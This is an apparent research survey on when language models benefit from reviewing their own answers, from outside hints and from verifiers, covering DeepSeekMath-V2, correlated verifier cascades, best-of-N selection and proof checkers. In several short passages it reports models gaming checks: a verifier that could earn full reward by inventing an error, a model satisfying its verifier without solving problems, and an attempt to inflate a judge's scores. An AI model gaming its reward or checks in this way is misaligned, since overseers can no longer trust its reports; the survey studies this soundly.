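A review can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, so its value depends on how many of each there are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. With R = 35% and H = 5%, a model that starts at 60% gains 11 points, while one that starts at 95% loses 3. The break-even point is R/(R + H), or 87.5%. A model that is already right 98% of the time would have to spoil fewer than about 0.7% of its right answers to benefit from the same reviews. A strong model therefore needs to be a very careful reviewer before an extra review is worth accepting automatically.

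Zhang tested 29 open models on three tasks. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most in mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though the review changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its starting score is suspiciously low, since a 7-billion-parameter model in Silver and colleagues' experiments solved 88% of such problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting or length limits.

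Zhang also trained simple classifiers to predict from the first response whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. But on cause-and-effect questions, the classifier for one Qwen3 model rejected a procedure that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

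Reviewing its own answer helps a model most when the answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the clauses one at a time. After a review, accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across the five models tested, at most 2.1% of answers changed from right to wrong.

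On multiple-choice questions requiring expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point. Knowing that an answer might be wrong doesn't help much on such questions without a way to test the alternatives. Stav and colleagues also had language models rate a set of reasoning tasks by how checkable they were, and gains tended to be larger on the more checkable tasks. They didn't compare reviews with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so voting might have done as well on some of the tasks.

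A model gains most from reviewing its own work when that work contains many errors, the model has the skill to fix them, and the task lets it test an answer directly.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade itself

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can find its own errors. For this paper, DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and to grade them without a reference solution. Before this training, the model tended to grade its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in them.

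The researchers first trained that verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found in a proof and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's.

Under that reward, a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with an invented error, and still receive the full reward. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on an invented error could earn nothing. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

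Next, they trained the proof writer to follow each proof with an assessment of it. If the verifier scores the proof s, the writer gives itself s′, and the meta-verifier rates the assessment m, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The table shows what this pays when the assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier (m = 1).

| Proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
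| Sound (s = 1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (s = 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Minor errors (s = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed (s = 0) | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatally flawed (s = 0) | 0 | 0.24 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, but a sound proof earns a much higher reward than an honest report of a bad one. The best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to fix the flaws it had found, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the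 real flaws in its own proofs.

The same model did all the writing and checking during the test, so it was reasoning without help. But it had learned to check from outside feedback, the experts' scores, until an automated process replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training.

Repeated checks explain part of the success. If each check has only a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if each check also has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, only about 27% of sound proofs will pass all 64, so it was very important to penalise invented errors. Checks by the same model aren't fully independent, and no number of them will expose a flaw that the model always accepts. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 4,096 checks per problem for the first batch of proofs alone.

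### Learning to find errors from a reference solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) introduce self-trained verification in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The method needs no human grading of proofs or checks. It relies on flaws being easier to find with a correct solution for comparison. The researchers show a model an attempt together with the reference solution and have it write feedback. They then train the same model to produce similar feedback without the reference. However, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in students' solutions even when given the reference solution.

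Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on Qwen3-8B, which alternated between writing a solution and reviewing it for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the model originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. Training helped more on science questions that the model had failed in every initial attempt, where accuracy was 1.5% without reviews, 2.1% with reviews from the untrained verifier and 21.0% with reviews from the trained one. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, so the model was getting better at satisfying the verifier but not at solving the problems.

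They also tried rewarding the verifier through a meta-verifier, using GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's, and found little effect. GPT-5.2 had no special training as a meta-verifier, so this doesn't contradict DeepSeek's result.

Another experiment separated noticing an error from explaining it. The researchers told the model truthfully whether each solution was right, so it did not have to detect errors itself, and varied only the feedback. Untrained feedback raised accuracy on the easier of two groups of mathematics problems by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and trained feedback added another 3.2 points. Explaining the error therefore helped even when the model had already been told that the solution was wrong.

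Practice at using feedback can also improve a model's first attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, Wu and Raghunathan trained the model further to revise its solutions in response to the trained verifier. Its first-attempt accuracy on the easier group of mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of extra ordinary training brought no improvement. Practice with the model's own untrained feedback gave much of the same benefit, raising first-attempt accuracy across both groups of problems from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for practice with the trained verifier.

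## When does a model need information from outside rather than more thinking?

A model can fail on a problem it is able to solve, or it can fail because it lacks something the solution requires. More thinking often helps in the first case, but in the second the model may keep rechecking its work without getting closer to a solution. Both can produce long stretches of doubt in the chain of thought, so an experiment is needed to tell them apart.

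### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

Lee and colleagues separate the two cases using state value, the share of continuations from a partial solution that reach the correct answer. In an execution bottleneck, the model can reach the correct answer but doesn't do so reliably. In a knowledge bottleneck, more thinking doesn't help because the model can't access information it needs. They sampled eight continuations from each partial solution and treated the case as an execution bottleneck if at least one was correct, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none was.

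Answer entropy distinguishes a model that is undecided from one that has settled on a wrong answer, which state value does not. It uses the earlier entropy formula, but replaces the token probabilities with the share of continuations that end in each final answer, so it is higher when the answers vary more. Lee and colleagues also add a small correction for sample size. The table uses the algebra problem whose correct answer is 28.

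| Final answers of eight continuations | State value | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 28 every time | 1 | 0 |
| 28 four times, 44 four times | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Eight different wrong answers | 0 | 2.08 |
| 44 every time | 0 | 0 |

Good reasoning moves towards a value of 1 and an entropy of 0. A confidently wrong model also has an entropy of 0, but its value is 0. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell these two cases apart, because the model always gives the same answer in both.

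### Hints and second looks

Lee and colleagues tested eight models, five from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma 4, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came from mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. For each model, they kept the problems it solved in 25–75% of its attempts. The experiments used about 272,000 continuations.

Most of these tests examined the models' own expressions of doubt. At 13,400 places where a model had written a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the researchers compared letting it continue with banning nine such words. Small models expressed doubt often, but it raised their state value less than it did for larger models. Doubt helped most when the model was undecided and could already reach the right answer.

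In a second experiment, they stopped failed attempts 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and inserted a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, is that correct?"), a hint relevant to the problem, or a hint written for another problem. The last was to check whether any inserted information would help. At knowledge bottlenecks, irrelevant hints did little, prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and relevant hints helped far more. These bottlenecks were more common in science than in mathematics, presumably because science questions depend more on specific facts. Smaller models needed information most often but used the hints less effectively.

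### Was the knowledge really missing?

Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't succeed, since a model with a 5% success rate has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Lee and colleagues checked this by drawing 64 new continuations from each of 160 partial solutions by Qwen3-4B. Of the 76 partial solutions with no success in the first eight continuations, 28 had at least one by the 64th. The model could therefore solve more than a third of these "knowledge" cases, though rarely. But relevant hints helped those 28 much more than prompts to reconsider did, so the label is still useful for deciding what to do next.

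The hints supplied strategies as well as facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, solved each problem first and then wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The hint mainly gave missing facts when a question depended on specialist knowledge. For mathematics, it described the key strategy or the direction of the derivation, which in the algebra problem might be "express the sum of squares through the sum and product of the roots". A model that succeeds after such a hint may have already known the theorem but not thought to use it.

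Some of these knowledge bottlenecks may instead be early commitment to a wrong assumption, which the hint dislodges. The set-up suggests that the hint experiment used the same selection of problems. If so, each model could solve every problem in at least a quarter of its attempts, so it must have had access to the necessary knowledge in some attempts and not in others. Comparing the hints with a fresh start from the bare question would help to separate the two explanations.

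### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model may have learned a fact even if it answers a simple question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two about the club and two about the band.

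GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those it hadn't stored.

The two tests aren't equally strict, which makes the gap look larger. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 66% of the time. The passage also narrows down the possible answers, so some "stored" facts may be good guesses. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, so the 95–98% may not apply to a constant in a specialist paper. Small models more often lack the fact. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 hadn't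 stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Thinking can help a model even with a question that has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one set of hard questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on that set and never matched the benefit of real thinking.

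The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the list with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking. Recalling facts is also risky, because chains containing an invented fact were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

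Current models may not make full use of this ability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, where these models evidently reason well without it. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved recall.

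### Recognising a fact without being able to produce it

A model may also recognise a fact that it can't produce. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 about facts in their original order, it recalled 82.9% of them, but only 74.0% when they reversed the order. When the models could choose from a list of answers, the reversed questions were no harder.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this difference the factual generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*. Judging is the stronger ability here, unlike in the best-of-N gap, where the verifier fell short. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it, and this ability lasted better when they were then trained on unrelated facts. When new training text changed an answer, the models started giving the new one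 but still accepted the old one too.

The researchers found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, using basketball scores from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people propose different scores, one of which is right. If the two judgments are independent, the model accepts only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve its ability to produce the scores.

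Recognition is most useful when a search result or another person has already narrowed the choice. An unaided model could list possible answers and look for one it recognises, but it would often accept wrong ones too. From a list of 20 scores with one right answer, GPT-5.4 would accept about 2.3 wrong ones on average (19 × 0.12), and it would accept the right one 80% of the time.

### Training a small model to ask

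Lee and colleagues used their distinction to train a system called FLyBy, in which a small model can ask larger ones short questions while it reasons. The larger models don't see the original problem, and they are told to give relevant facts or formulas but no final answer. The software rejects questions that copy long phrases from the problem. Training began with 95 attempts in which asking a single question had turned a failing solution into a successful one. Reinforcement learning then taught the small model when a question would help enough to justify asking it, and the model learned to ask several in one attempt.

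The table shows results on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. Costs are for eight attempts, in thousandths of a dollar.

| System | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 4.8% | 21.2% | 10.6 |
| Trained to search Wikipedia | 7.2% | 25.8% | 8.4, excluding search |
| One question before reasoning | 14.0% | 34.1% | 8.6 |
| FLyBy, 4 billion parameters | 16.9% | 46.0% | 7.4 |
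| Qwen3-14B alone | 22.0% | 41.6% | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 43.6% | 56.9% | 50.1 |

FLyBy's pass@8 was more than double that of the model it started from. Qwen3-14B was still more accurate with a single attempt, so FLyBy, the smaller system, has an advantage only if there is some way to pick the right answer from several. Reinforcement learning without outside questions left pass@8 at 21.6%, which suggests the gain came from the questions rather than extra training. At the points where FLyBy asked a question, doing so raised the state value by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while further thinking barely changed it.

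In one physics problem, FLyBy calculated the air resistance on a cylindrical antenna using the area of its circular end. The result looked too small, so it asked for the correct formula. The reply gave the relevant area as diameter times length, and the model redid the calculation. Two of eight continuations succeeded before the question, and all eight did afterwards. This was an execution bottleneck by the definition above, yet outside information still helped. A system deciding whether to ask therefore needs to weigh the likely gain against the drawbacks of asking, even if the model might eventually succeed alone.

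The larger models may still have done some of the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the replies but turned off its thinking, its accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2%. So the replies rarely gave away the answer, but they could have contained a decisive idea that still needed working out.

### What different kinds of help supply

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to find the right passage and work out how to apply it. Mohsin and colleagues point out that poor ranking and limited space for retrieved text can leave out relevant information. The Wikipedia search in the table is a weak example of retrieval because Wikipedia covers little of the research-level mathematics in the test.

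Code execution mostly helps with calculation errors, as in the *PHYRD* physics tests. A stronger model can supply a fact and the idea of where to use it, but it can also be wrong.

An older comparison suggests that outside information matters more than reflection. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Reflexion, the note-writing method from the maze experiment, on several models, mostly from 2024. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.0% when the method included external tools and fell to 69.5% without them. The test used only about 100 questions.

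### Receiving information and using it

A model may repeat an error even after receiving a correct explanation of it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose mainly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the researchers estimated the models could reach by using all the feedback. Even the best models fell 15–25% short on AIME problems and 3–8% short on GPQA.

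Between 62.8% and 100% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors came from failing to use clear feedback, depending on the test and the version of the model. Another language model labeled the cause of each error, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

The multiple-choice tests provide the clearest evidence that models resist feedback. On a question with four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options. Failures on trivia questions are harder to interpret, because feedback that withholds a name may not help a model that never learned it. The model may lack the knowledge rather than resist the feedback.

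The researchers found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of steps in the problem. Different models got stuck on different questions. Raising the temperature helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but didn't fully solve the problem.

More specific feedback can work much better. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) marked answers in 11 subjects against checklists and told each model which items it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% within five turns, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7 points. Without this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points. The checklists came from marking criteria or reference answers, so an item could nearly state what was missing and leave the model less to work out than in *Feedback Friction*.

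*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used writing tasks that a program can check, such as producing a text with an exact number of words, so the feedback was certain to be correct. The program listed every remaining violation, and each model had eight chances to revise. Across 19 models, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest current models can therefore follow exact feedback almost perfectly on these tasks. Counting words requires no difficult derivation, though, so they might still struggle to use a correct hint in a hard proof.

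The larger model didn't always do better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, included an exact copy of an earlier draft. In 83 such runs by Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the earlier conversation made the model 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next revision, but final success rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. A fresh start helped the model abandon its earlier approach, as it did in long research runs, but didn't ensure that the model found a better one.

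A model can also cite information that doesn't support its claim. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test in which a verifier judges a step with the cited passages visible and again with them blanked out. If the verifier puts the probability that the step is supported at p₁ with the passages and p₀ without them, and the model states a confidence of c, the test compares

evidence provided = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀), evidence required = KL(c ‖ p₀),

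where KL measures how far one probability is from another, in bits. Suppose the model is 95% confident, and the passages raise the verifier's probability from 50% to 70%. They provide about 0.12 bits, while the stated confidence requires 0.71, so the citation doesn't justify the claim. The test measures whether the passages support the step, which is different from whether the model used them to write it.

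The timing of the information matters too. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) changed a fact in a passage, such as the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and had a model reason from the altered version. They then restored the original passage and had the model answer without further thinking. When models answered by continuing their reasoning, they repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6–87.0% of cases. On one test, gpt-oss-20b followed the corrected passage 24.0% of the time when it continued its reasoning, but 78.0% of the time when it received the same reasoning and passage in a new request. For two of the three models tested both ways, most of the improvement came from the order of the text, because the new request put the passage last.

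Letting the models reason again corrected most of these conflicts, but telling them to verify the old reasoning didn't. Information also helped more when it came before the reasoning. On questions that require several facts, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% when irrelevant passages surrounded the useful ones throughout. Removing the irrelevant passages just before the answer raised the score to 39.5%, and removing them before the model started reasoning raised it to 47.0%.

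## How reliable must an outside check be?

An outside check can catch errors that a model misses in its own work, but checks make mistakes too. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct, and a check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, so only half of the accepted answers are correct, even though the check classifies 90% of all the answers correctly.

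The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of correct answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted).

In the example, this is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1. If only 1% of the candidates were correct, the odds would be 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, and an accepted answer would be right about 8% of the time. Harder problems therefore need stricter checks. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the check can accept about one in 1,000 wrong answers when 10% of candidates are correct, but only about one in 11,000 when 1% are.

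A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers that passed the first check and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers that pass both are correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first check, it accepts all 180 answers and the share that is correct stays at 50%.

### Checks that share some blind spots

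Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose each check accepts 2% of the half of wrong answers that are easy to catch and 18% of the half that are hard to catch, an average of 10%. The first check lets through 9 of the easy errors and 81 of the hard ones. The second check accepts about 15 of these 90, because most of them are hard to catch, so about 85% of the remaining answers are right instead of 90%.

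Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. If the checks never reject a correct answer, the share of answers that are right after passing k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) × mₖ),

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. The table shows a case in which half the candidates are correct, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

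| Checks passed | Right, if checks were independent | Right, with correlation | Failures understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 |

These figures come from the formula and simulated data, so they show how misleading it can be to assume independence, but they don't measure how correlated real verifiers are.

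If some errors pass every check, more checks can also improve accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose 18 of the 900 wrong answers in the opening example always pass. Even an unlimited number of checks that never rejected a correct answer would leave 100 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 85% of the remaining answers would be correct. The 64 repeated checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 are limited in the same way.

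Extra checks can do harm, because real checks also reject some correct answers. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, yet repeating it enough times drives the share of correct answers towards zero. This happens when wrong answers that almost always pass are more common than correct answers that almost always pass.

Han advises changing the kind of check rather than adding more of the same. Switching to another company's model may not be enough. Han cites a study in which nine leading judge models from seven families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A program or a measurement is more likely to fail on different cases than a model does.

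### Why more samples can favour wrong answers

Best-of-N is especially sensitive to a verifier's errors because it returns the highest-scoring candidate, however unusual that candidate is. Suppose a verifier scores every correct answer 8 and most wrong answers lower, but one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer that scores 10. If 10% of candidates are correct, the chance of returning a correct answer first rises with N and then falls toward zero.

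| Candidates sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 4,096 | 2% |

A small sample rarely contains the misleading answer, while a large one almost always does.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) produced this pattern with short programs built from six operations. They scored each program by the fraction of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. When they chose among candidates by running the programs, the average score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they chose with a simple learned verifier that used only the operations and their order, the average score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. With a richer set of programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling.

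A verifier can overrate selected candidates even when nobody tries to fool it. Reddy M and Karmakar also had a language model try to get higher scores from a judge model, but it failed. Selecting from ordinary samples still produced candidates whose judged quality was far above their real quality.

They also derive a simple relation for the case where true quality and verifier score both follow a bell curve. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages,

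expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, so a verifier with ρ = 0.5 delivers half of the possible gain. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, it delivered 50.2%. The cost in extra samples is steep. The best of 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the half-correlated verifier gains about 1.25, and a perfect verifier would gain that much from just six candidates.

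The relation predicts actual results poorly when the bell-curve assumption fails. In the larger program test, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the perfect verifier's result at 4,096 candidates. Some language-model judges did much better than their correlation implied, reaching 74% at 32 candidates with a correlation of about 0.12. Best-of-N depends on whether the best candidates get the highest scores, which an overall correlation may not reflect. A version of the relation based on rankings predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

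### What a group of weak verifiers can do

An older, smaller model can perform much better if something reliably picks out its correct answers. With a perfect verifier, Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70-billion-parameter version on a set of competition problems. Without one, much of that gain is lost because the model generates correct answers that are not selected, a shortfall called the generation-verification gap.

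In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 imperfect verifiers to choose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training. The verifiers were judge and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so averaging their scores gave bad verifiers too much influence. Weighting them by accuracy raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points, but this version used the correct answers to set the weights.

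Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights almost without an answer key. It turns each verifier's score into an accept or reject vote and looks at how often pairs of verifiers vote the same way. If two verifiers err independently, then

P(both accept) = c × a₁a₂ + (1 − c) × b₁b₂,

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a₁ and a₂ are the shares of correct answers that the verifiers accept, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of wrong ones. A small labelled sample gives an estimate of c. With enough pairs, there are enough equations to estimate how accurate each verifier is.

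Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tests, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. This was 14.5% better than taking the model's first answer and 13.5% better than majority voting. But the equation assumes independent errors, and verifiers that miss the same errors would agree with one another and look more accurate than they are. Weaver's success shows that its verifiers differed in useful ways, but the errors they all miss still limit its accuracy.

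### When guidance loses to plain sampling

A verifier can also guide a tree search while the model is still writing. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested a version that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest verifier scores at each step. It used two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and its verifiers were state-value estimators and process reward models.

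With one finished solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model solved over 20% more grade-school problems than plain sampling. With 32 solutions per problem, it solved about 5% fewer grade-school problems and nearly 30% fewer competition problems. Guidance hurt more on harder problems. With a state-value verifier and 32 solutions, DeepSeekMath scored 3.1 points lower than with plain sampling on the easiest competition problems and 23.9 points lower on the hardest.

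A guided search can't recover a path it has discarded. If a solution has ten steps and the verifier keeps at least one workable path 97% of the time at each step, the search finishes with a workable path only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Plain sampling discards nothing, so its chance of including a correct solution keeps rising as it draws more samples. Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of failed searches guided by the state-value verifier to a step where workable paths existed and the verifier discarded them all.

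The comparison favours plain sampling in one respect, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even though a weak verifier could fail to pick out the correct one.

### What each kind of check can certify

Checks differ in their error rates and in how much they establish when they succeed. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes ranking checks by where their standard of correctness comes from and what an acceptance guarantees. The table applies that idea to four common checks, from weakest to strongest.

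| Check | What acceptance establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A model found no serious error | Anything the judge misses |
| Tests on sample inputs | The program works on those inputs | Every other input |
| Running a program over all cases | The result holds in every case the program covers | The program may test the wrong condition |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not mean what its author intended |

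A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 100 random tests about 99% of the time. More tests are more likely to catch the failure, but tests can't rule out failures unless they cover every input.

Yin also separates correctness from completeness. In the earlier algebra problem, substituting 3 + √5 into the equation confirms that it is a root but doesn't reveal the other root, 3 − √5, because the check only tests proposed answers. Showing that there are exactly two roots takes an argument about the whole equation. Yin places a second language model at the bottom of the ranking because its mistakes may have the same causes as those of the model it judges.

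### Model judges reading proofs

Model judges are still necessary because most mathematical research is written in ordinary language and experts have limited time to review it. Wrongly rejecting a rare valid proof can be worse here than reading an extra invalid one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how many invalid proofs a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

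The OSVerify system splits the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer repeatedly divides a proof into smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. The validator then checks one suspected error at a time, which turns out to be easier than judging a whole proof, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms a serious error.

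The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs that each of four methods rejected on three sets of problems. All four used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen to imitate the case where problems are beyond a verifier's own ability.

| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote over repeated verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
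| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many valid proofs, so it could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. If 10% of research proofs were valid, an expert with no verifier would read ten proofs for each valid one. At the rates in the last column, voting would reduce that to about 7.1, OSVerify to 5.0 and the trained version to 4.6. These gains depend on setting the rejection threshold well, and the First Proof set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one of them to be rejected.

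With stronger models, the same system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. Liu also describes an early draft of a number theory proof that passed 12 rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. This fits Han's argument that a different kind of check can be more useful than another similar one. However, this is a single case, and Liu helped develop OSVerify.

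Another approach is to make the verifier justify every step in more detail than the original proof does. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an agent recorded which earlier statements and outside theorems each step relied on. A step passed only if the agent could fill in the reasoning and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. The test used 21 research proofs that experts had already judged, 11 of them valid.

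| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

The strict agent accepted no invalid proofs, but it gave only 18 correct verdicts in total, the same as the simpler sentence-by-sentence method. It rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One of these proofs assumed, as specialists do, that a certain kind of matrix has no zeros on its diagonal, although the stated definition allows them.

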